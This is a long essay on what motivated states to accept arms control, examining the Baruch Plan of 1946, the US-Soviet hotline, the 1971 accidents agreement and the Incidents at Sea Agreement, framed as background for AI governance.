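# Which Threats Have Moved States to Accept Arms Control, and What This Implies for AI

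## How to tell what moved a state to sign

In arms control, states that might one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons or military conduct. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but arms control is older than these and also includes caps on warships, bans on poison gas, and demilitarised zones along borders. Agreements range from treaties with elaborate inspections to tacit understandings.

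The usual definition of arms control comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 described it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for members of the US Congress, still uses this wording. Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies have common interests even in military matters, because both can lose a war that neither wanted. This idea was less obvious then than it sounds now. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalled that Americans of the late 1950s who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding soft on communism, and that most people treated disarmament and military policy as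 separate subjects.

Their definition describes what agreements are good for, not why a particular government signs one. Robert Bowie, another writer of the period, defined arms control more plainly as "any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability", a definition Michael Krepon revived in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Bowie's definition is safer for a study of motives because it also covers agreements a government signs to gain time or to hold a rival back.

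Nonproliferation is the branch of arms control that deals with who may have a weapon, rather than how many its owners may keep. The Congressional Research Service lists it as a policy tool separate from arms control, but the two overlap heavily. Disarmament means getting rid of a kind of weapon completely.

### Framings and motives

Anyone who calls for limits on a weapon has to name a danger. The danger that someone puts forward as the reason for an agreement is a framing, and five framings come up again and again:

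- The rival-advantage framing is the argument that without limits an opponent will gain a military lead. Between the world wars France insisted that any general limits on arms come with inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that France had no other way to assure itself that Germany was still the weaker power.
- The accident framing is the argument that war or disaster may come about though nobody intended it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to a passage from Arthur Schlesinger that Jervis quotes, President Kennedy was less afraid of what the Soviet leader intended than of "human error, of something going terribly wrong down the line".
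- The humanitarian framing is the argument that a weapon causes unacceptable suffering, above all to civilians. The governments that prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities from the air in 1907 took this line.
- The spread framing is the argument that a weapon will reach further states or non-state groups. As the Soviet Union collapsed in late 1991, many members of the US Congress feared that its weapons would end up in other hands, and Congress paid for programmes to prevent it.
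- The shared-catastrophe framing is the argument that a technology could destroy all sides together. In a 1973 agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, the United States and the Soviet Union made removing the danger of nuclear war an "objective of their policies".

A motive is the consideration that moved the decision-makers, as far as private records and conduct show it. Framing and motive can coincide, but they differed at least in part at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899.

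In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the foreign envoys in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted a conference to secure lasting peace and halt the growth of armaments. Ministers in other capitals immediately asked what was in it for Russia. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, gives two answers. Russia was trying to modernise its industry and felt the cost of arms more painfully than Germany and Austria-Hungary did. And Austria was fitting out its army with new artillery, which Russia hoped not to have to match. A story in the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) points the same way: it traces the plan to a paper by the Russian war minister, at a moment when Russia and Austria both faced heavy spending on guns. (This is a New Zealand newspaper repeating a London newspaper's correspondent nine years later, so it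 should not carry much weight.)

But cynicism doesn't fully explain the Tsar's motives either. He had seen a book by Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that new technology had made war pointless and unthinkable. Best admits that the evidence runs out and conjectures that the Tsar's motives were "mixed". The conference achieved nothing on disarmament.

Public speeches are weak evidence of motive because leaders use them to help strike one bargain abroad and another at home, often with people who want opposite things. A president who hopes that a treaty will lock in a lead can tell his generals so, but he can hardly tell the other side. He can safely talk to both about peace and common danger. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that during the Cold War US leaders privately judged proposals by the relative advantage they gave each superpower. Speeches do show which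 arguments a government expected to persuade people, but these may differ from its own reasons for signing.

### Evidence that gets closer

The obvious place to start is private records: minutes, memos, diaries, and later interviews with officials. But officials argue for their own side even in private, and they may write what they think a president wants to hear. The records are also fuller for one side than the other, as the opening of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) shows. For the American side of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Vaynman can draw on interviews that two of President Reagan's advisers gave in 1990 about a meeting in a Miami hotel room. For the Soviet side, there are memos from late 1986 on Reagan's troubles at home, but on the main question Vaynman has to write that Soviet leaders "must have wondered" whether the United States was now serious. Most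 claims about Soviet motives involve a similar inference.

A danger that had existed for twenty years cannot by itself explain why two governments signed in the twenty-first, so it also helps to ask what changed just before they signed. Jervis observed that obstacles to arms control that were enormous under the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev vanished under Mikhail Gorbachev, and he credited changes inside the Soviet Union more than any technical breakthrough or shift in the balance of power. Nuclear war would have been a catastrophe under both leaders. But whatever removed the last obstacle may not be what made the governments want an agreement.

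The terms of an agreement often reveal more about why states signed it than the speeches do, and what the negotiators left unrestricted matters as much as what they limited. At The Hague in 1899, the delegates discussed gas, balloons, bombardment and soft-nosed bullets with the stated aim of sparing suffering. Best points out that no one mentioned machine guns or shrapnel. It is hard to see why the delegates would have left those out if suffering alone had guided their choice.

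An agreement's terms can also mislead about why a state signed, because states mostly limit what they can check. Monitoring is how one party learns whether another is keeping an agreement, using methods that range from satellites to inspectors at the factory gate. The monitoring trade-off is that access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz described this to colleagues as a balance between how intrusive inspections had to be and what that intrusiveness would do to America's security.

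Ease of verification shapes treaties in ways that have little to do with fear. The most successful naval limits between the world wars covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that spies could count such ships without inspections, so the limits don't show that admirals worried only about capital ships. Similarly, Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles when the real concern was the nuclear warheads on top, which were harder to verify.

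The strength of the inspections also doesn't measure how much the signatories feared the weapon. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively the parties could verify them. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the convention banning biological weapons scored under 19, while Open Skies, an agreement on observation flights, scored 36. Wan and colleagues attribute such outliers more to the political conditions of the negotiation than to the danger of the weapons. The scores depend on weights they chose, so the ranking is rough, but the mismatch for biological weapons is large enough to take seriously.

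Which states stayed out also matters. More than 120 states signed the ban on antipersonnel landmines in December 1997, but a number of major countries, including the United States, did not. Their absence suggests that those governments did not think the weapon's danger outweighed its usefulness to them. It is weaker evidence of what moved the states that joined, since some of them may have given up nothing they wanted.

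Finally, a state's behavior after the danger recedes can help show why it signed. A government that feared a rival's lead should lose interest once it has a lead of its own to exploit, while one that signed out of horror at the weapon should still keep to the ban. Leaving is stronger evidence than staying, because a state may stay only out of habit. Lamberth and Scharre mention that domestic institutions in democracies make compliance hard to abandon, so a state may keep to a treaty even after its opponent has broken it.

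An invented case shows how these signs fit together. Two hostile countries, Arvia and Belmark, face each other across a strait, and both are buying fast missile boats. They sign a treaty, and both presidents give the same speech about sparing the region a war.

Suppose they were worried about a series of near-collisions. Their negotiators would write rules about safe distances, radio contact and notice of exercises, but would not limit the number of boats. Each side would willingly tell the other where its boats were, since a well-informed opponent is less likely to blunder, and both would want every other navy in the strait to join. If the boats later moved elsewhere, both sides would stop using the rules and nobody would object.

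Suppose instead that Arvia feared Belmark's larger shipyards, and Belmark feared Arvia's better missiles. The treaty would cap boats and missile ranges. The negotiators would spend months defining a boat, argue about inspectors in the shipyards, and insist on a clause letting either state withdraw. They might not address near-collisions at all. If Arvia built a bigger shipyard ten years later, it would probably become less keen on the cap. The speech would not have helped distinguish this treaty from the first.

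### Why the failures count

Looking only at what the great treaties had in common can't separate the causes of agreement from things that are always present. Suppose leaders spoke of shared catastrophe before every treaty they signed. This would look like a cause until we learned that they had spoken the same way before every negotiation that collapsed.

States rarely agree to arms control. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since the earliest identifiable one in 1713. That is seven or eight a decade worldwide, only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and excludes unwritten agreements, but adjusting for either would not make arms control common.

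Failures are harder to find than treaties because they get less publicity. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, a dataset by Kreps, helps by listing agreements that states proposed after 1945, whether or not they took effect. It still misses ideas that no government proposed.

A failed negotiation also counts as evidence against a motive only if monitoring was feasible at the time. Talks may collapse because leaders were not frightened enough, or because they were frightened but could find no safe way to check on each other. Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to argue that the monitoring trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, so they would expect many failures from lack of safe monitoring. Vaynman's later book adds that political upheaval inside the rival state helps explain when agreements appear.

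### When there is more than one motive

All of this assumes that a state has a single motive for signing, which Maurer gives reasons to doubt. People disagree about what causes wars, so they want different things from arms control. Those who blame arms makers and militaries want disarmament, to shrink the institutions that benefit from war. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means limiting such weapons while leaving each side able to deter the other. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means keeping the dangerous state weaker than the trustworthy one. In Maurer's account, the agreements that succeeded served several of these purposes at once.

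The main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted the treaty for stability. Leaders of the Defense Department believed that America was ahead in the technology but that Congress would not pay to deploy much of it, so they wanted to hold the Soviets to the same low level in the meantime. The treaty suited both groups. It capped deployment, left research free, and included a right to withdraw, which the Americans who sought advantage had insisted on. By the 1980s advocates of disarmament also supported the treaty, as a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons.

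If a state had several motives for signing, it is more useful to ask which of them the agreement depended on than to look for a single motive. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, the treaty still had supporters among those who wanted stability, but those who wanted advantage had given up on it because they thought the new technology was ready. For the United States, then, the hope of advantage looks necessary and the other purposes look insufficient. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, but finds some reason to believe that Soviet leaders also wanted a margin of superiority.

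## The Baruch Plan of 1946: fear of shared catastrophe without agreement

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body take over every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy. It offered to give up its own bombs once that body was working. The proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. It is a natural first test of the shared-catastrophe framing, because American bombs had destroyed two cities less than a year earlier and the danger was already clear. Even so, the talks ended without an agreement.

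Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about later technologies, including AI. Here too, there is less evidence about the Soviet side.

### From warning to plan

The physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, warned them of a post-war arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

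After Hiroshima the same argument came from inside the US government. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet Union. In September 1945, shortly before retiring, he gave that up and proposed a covenant under which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bombs it had. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, made a similar case to President Truman in a memorandum now among Truman's papers. He argued that secrecy was futile and that only cooperation could prevent a race towards mutual destruction. Acheson gave this advice privately, which suggests that he, at least, was motivated by fear of a shared catastrophe and did not only use it to frame his case.

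In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, drafted most of it.

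Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb. If states ran their own plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. The consultants thought inspection alone could not do this, so they proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that made bomb material. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for, so cheating would be easy to recognise. The Authority would also spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none of them would gain a large advantage.

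States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped nobody could easily turn into a bomb. The technique was speculative, and their hope proved wrong. The handover of the American bombs would come last, and the report gave no date for ending production and did not settle whether the UN would destroy the bombs or keep them. Oppenheimer and the other consultants admitted that sharing knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb.

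### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had pledged in writing that there would be "no disclosures without safeguards". Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but let private industry do the mining and refining, and he made a survey of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's first jobs.

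Baruch's largest change was to propose that the treaty fix penalties in advance, with no veto to protect a violator. Each of the five great powers could veto decisions of the UN Security Council, and so could block any penalty against itself. The United States would still give up its bombs last. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock only when the system of control was in effective operation and the punishments were in place.

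In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech that opened the talks on 14 June, Baruch (1946) told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". But he also made the more traditional argument that a country would need a guarantee of safety before it would "relinquish any winning weapons". This condition was very demanding, because the guarantee he described had to cover other weapons as well as atomic ones, and perhaps war itself.

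### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would then consider how to exchange scientific information and check compliance.

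The Soviet draft referred to weapons of "mass destruction" and called violations a crime against humanity. Both governments described the danger in extreme terms, but each proposed that the other take the first risk.

In July, at a private meeting, Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet line softened in the autumn, a change the historian David Holloway traces through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days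 later. Soviet views probably had not changed, since Skobel'tsyn's complaint was about how the Soviet position looked, and a draft directive of November 1948 still treated limits on atomic production as useless without a prior ban on the weapons.

On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report built on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a "historic agreement" in the New York Herald Tribune and wrote that the veto over punishments was the only major point of divergence. Yet Gromyko had repeated his demand for an early ban that morning. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. Talks continued until November 1949.

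Neither side had slowed its weapons programme in the meantime. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. In 1946 his scientists were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, but they tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Where the talks broke down

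The veto was probably the least important issue, although it took up the most time. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever the voting rules were. Acheson also thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the veto, but by then Baruch had told the public so often that this was vital that he had little room to retreat. The Soviets had a broader reason to keep the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Skobel'tsyn expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

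The order of steps was a harder problem. If the American scheme had collapsed after the survey and the first inspections, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, and would also have known where the Soviet uranium and laboratories were. If the Soviet scheme had collapsed after its first three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, though its scientists would still have known how to make more, and nobody would have inspected anything in the Soviet Union. Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the game began. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the American order of steps as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away early and lost little.

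Better sequencing might have narrowed that gap, but it could not have solved the problem of inspection. To rule out a secret Soviet bomb, inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in a closed country, and their findings would also have served as a target list. Soviet leaders had grounds to worry about this, because several senior American generals argued during the American nuclear monopoly for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

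The monitoring trade-off applied to the United States too, because full openness would have shown Stalin how weak the American atomic monopoly was. One American war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had far fewer. Even Truman did not know how few until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and he was visibly shocked.

Beneath these disputes, both governments wanted the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress in January 1946 that if there were to be atomic weapons in the world, America must have "the best, the biggest and the most". He usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and many officials who believed him thought the United States would win an arms race. Stalin wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and the historians on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely find little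 sign that he feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. In October 1946 Molotov publicly warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" on the other.

### Was either side sincere?

Historians mostly agree that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it, but they are much less sure about Baruch. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's survey, the prevailing view is that he was weakly committed to international control, if at all, and preferred no deal to one with real concessions. Shane Maddock goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Truman seems to have been interested in early 1946 but to have lost interest by midyear, as he came to think that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

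The State Department's published records, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, suggest that an offer could be honest even when the people making it expected a refusal. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by Baruch's aide John Hancock, records that Oppenheimer, visiting in April 1946, thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He still wanted to make an honourable proposal, to find out whether the Soviets had the will to cooperate. In June the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, sent Washington a more calculating version of this idea (State Department, 1946). Smith thought inspection was the basic issue and suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons. If the Soviets refused or equivocated, their pretensions "will have been exposed for what they are worth".

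About two months into the talks, the American negotiators had not decided whether they meant the central promise of their own plan. In June Baruch had told the world that America stood ready to "proscribe and destroy" the bomb. At a meeting later that summer, recorded in the State Department files, Admiral Turner worried that the public now believed the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs, an opinion he felt "might be dangerous". Hancock said the delegation's thinking "had not completely jelled" on whether there should be any atomic bombs in the world.

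There is less disagreement about the Soviet side. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept Gromyko's proposal and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Holloway, a little more cautiously, finds that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the negotiations, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He was recalling this in old age and the decision was never his, but his claim fits what Stalin did.

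Scholars disagree more about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, takes the hopeful view that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson's effort had succeeded. Wu faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. They argue that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, rough military parity, or far less conflict over Europe and Asia.

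The timing favours Zaidi and Dafoe. Stalin's crash programme began ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. But the Americans never really tested a softer offer. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes presented a version in Moscow that left out key passages on stages. This angered Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. Any offer generous enough to tempt Stalin would also have had to be acceptable to Congress.

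The case shows that talk of shared catastrophe is not enough to produce agreement, even when some of the officials involved sincerely believe it. It is a weaker test of fear itself, because the people with the final say do not seem to have been very afraid. Scientists and many ordinary Americans were afraid, though in September 1945 about 70% of the public still opposed sharing the bomb's secret, while 90% doubted that the country could keep it. This one failure also does not show that fear is useless, since fear of a catastrophe helped persuade the only government with atomic bombs to offer, at least on paper, to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got that far, and they think one change that might have rescued international control was much greater worry among leaders about an arms race.

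## Hotlines and rules at sea, 1963 to 1998: agreements driven by fear of accidents

By October 1962, leaders plainly had the fear of accidents that they had lacked in 1946. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, the US Navy had blockaded the island, and President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were trying to negotiate an end to the crisis by letter.

Letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy took hours to arrive. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October and the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that translating, encoding, decoding and delivering a letter could take up to 24 hours. On 28 October Khrushchev broadcast his message over the radio, and Kennedy replied before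 the official text had arrived (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

Meanwhile, the armed forces were causing incidents that neither leader wanted. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the same day troops in Cuba shot down another U-2, killing its pilot. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes Khrushchev's complaint to Kennedy that the stray plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber".

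That night a Soviet submarine, B-59, surfaced among American warships and aircraft that were shining searchlights and firing around it. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. According to fellow officers' accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), he ordered a dive and called for his nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed him, and in that time another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down.

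The submarine incident is now probably the most famous of the three, but it can't have motivated any agreement in 1963. The Americans didn't know about it, and the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962. The leaders did know about the planes and the late letters.

### The hotline

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea of a direct line between the two capitals to at least 1958, before the crisis. An official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) shows that by July 1962 both governments had included better communications between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties. But Moscow would not separate this measure from the rest of its disarmament programme.

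Two months after the crisis, the United States offered the link as a separate measure. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. The danger of accidental war was hardly greater in April 1963 than the previous July, so the leaders' experience of the crisis best explains the change.

American officials seem to have been motivated by the fear of accidents they cited. The working paper that proposed the hotline dealt with war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication", and Kennedy (1963) gave the same reason in public on the day of signing. He also hoped that larger agreements would follow, as the test ban did that summer. The Soviet motive is harder to establish. Khrushchev's remark about the bomber fits a fear of accidents, but it was also a useful complaint about American spy flights.

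The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* explains. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government supplied the other with printing equipment and the tapes for decoding its messages, but neither had to reveal anything about its forces.

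Leaders can use a hotline to make threats as well as to reassure each other. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages. According to the official history, the United States used the line to keep its fleet movements from being misunderstood. But according to Miller, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that Soviet military action might lead to a clash between the two countries, and President Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used the hotline "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. Both governments kept the line and modernised it several times, which suggests that they valued it, although it cost them very little to keep.

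### The accidents agreement of 1971

In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and some of them crashed. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. Its four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares, where two burst and scattered plutonium. In January 1968 another bomber crashed with four bombs near the American base at Thule in Greenland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but if either had, it could have been mistaken for an attack.

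The superpowers took up the problem during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, their negotiations on long-range missiles and missile defences. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the delegations shared enough concern about accidental war in early discussions to set up two working groups, one on nuclear incidents and one on improving the hotline. The governments signed both resulting agreements on 30 September 1971.

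Under the accidents agreement, each side must tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, any unidentified objects its warning systems detect, and any apparent interference with those systems, if the event could create a risk of war. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory towards the other country. The two sides use the hotline for urgent messages.

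The duty to prevent accidents is much weaker. Each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". There are no inspections, and it is hard to see how one government could prove that the other had broken this promise.

Fear of accidents may not have been the Soviets' only motive. Kissinger recalled in his memoirs that in 1970 Soviet negotiators privately suggested joint action against a "provocative" attack by a third nuclear power, which he took to mean China. The Americans refused, and the final text contains no such provision, but the episode suggests that the Soviets also saw talks about accidents as a way to draw the United States into their quarrel with China.

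### Rules for warships

Near-misses were more frequent at sea, and the crews could see them coming. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes how the Soviet navy grew in the mid-1960s from a coastal force into one that sailed to the same trouble spots as the U.S. Navy. The two navies' ships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and practised attacks.

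The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) describes two collisions between American and Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* was keeping a Soviet destroyer away from an aircraft carrier. One observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards over two hours before the ships collided. The next day a different Soviet destroyer collided with the *Walker*. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and each government blamed the other.

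The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, suggested giving American captains guidance on protecting their ships, including by using weapons. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, called this irresponsible and asked readers of *Izvestiya* to imagine warships shooting at each other whenever they collided. Five years later, he signed the agreement meant to prevent such clashes.

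The United States proposed talks on rules at sea in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept for more than two years. On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer crossed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* to disrupt its flying. The carrier struck the destroyer, and two Soviet sailors died. Moscow accepted the American invitation the next day. Governments rarely decide that quickly, so the collision may only have hastened a decision already in preparation. The growth of the Soviet fleet probably mattered too, since a navy with more ships far from home has more to lose from reckless sailing.

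Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in two sessions of nine days each. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching its ships. It banned mock attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge and dropping dangerous objects nearby. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft.

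The agreement did not cover encounters between submarines, because the Americans insisted on leaving them out. Submarines can also collide, but they depend on staying hidden, and rules for their encounters might have made them easier to find. The Americans seem to have cared more about keeping an advantage here than about preventing an accident.

The two navies sent complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies, and their delegations met once a year to review them. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a test of this system in 1980. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The US Navy considered postponing that May's review. M. J.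 Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might use a delay to claim that the agreement needed renegotiating. The delegation went to Moscow, where its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans declined the more lavish entertainment.

The reviews changed how the navies behaved. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how they flew alongside Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The two navies were still meeting in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017).

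The evidence that incidents became rarer is weaker than the agreement's reputation suggests. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He gave no counts with this remark, and he ran one of the navies concerned. Any comparison would also depend on what officers counted as an incident, which a formal complaints channel could easily change. Relations were already improving in 1972, and that might have calmed captains even without an agreement. Lehman's examples of specific practices that stopped after a complaint are better evidence than the general trend.

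Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the message centres the superpowers agreed to set up in 1987 have proved their worth, but admit that the centres' contribution to reducing risk is also hard to measure.

### Safety devices and reactor accidents

If a rival's accident could start a war, it might make sense to give the rival better safety equipment. The main candidate for sharing was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. But a rival with secure locks may feel freer to spread its weapons around or keep them ready to fire, and explaining the locks can reveal how one's own weapons work.

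American practice has varied. In the early 1960s officials told the Soviet Union about the locks in general terms, partly through a public speech, and in the 1990s the United States helped Russia secure its warheads. But it declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that much depends on the technology. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device takes hands-on teaching, which exposes more secrets and requires scientists on both sides who already trust each other. On this view, a government may want a rival's weapons to be safe and still withhold help that would reveal too much about its own weapons programme.

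States found it easier to agree on civilian reactors. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation may significantly affect them across a border, and the other provides for emergency help. The Soviet government, which had a reputation to repair, supported both. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they choose.

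### China and the unanswered calls

Other NATO members followed the United States in signing agreements with the Soviet Union like the one of 1972. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve signatories from NATO, including the United States. China was more reluctant. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries made an agreement that the Federation of American Scientists titles "Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety". It set up regular meetings but no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. That April the two governments also agreed on a hotline between their leaders.

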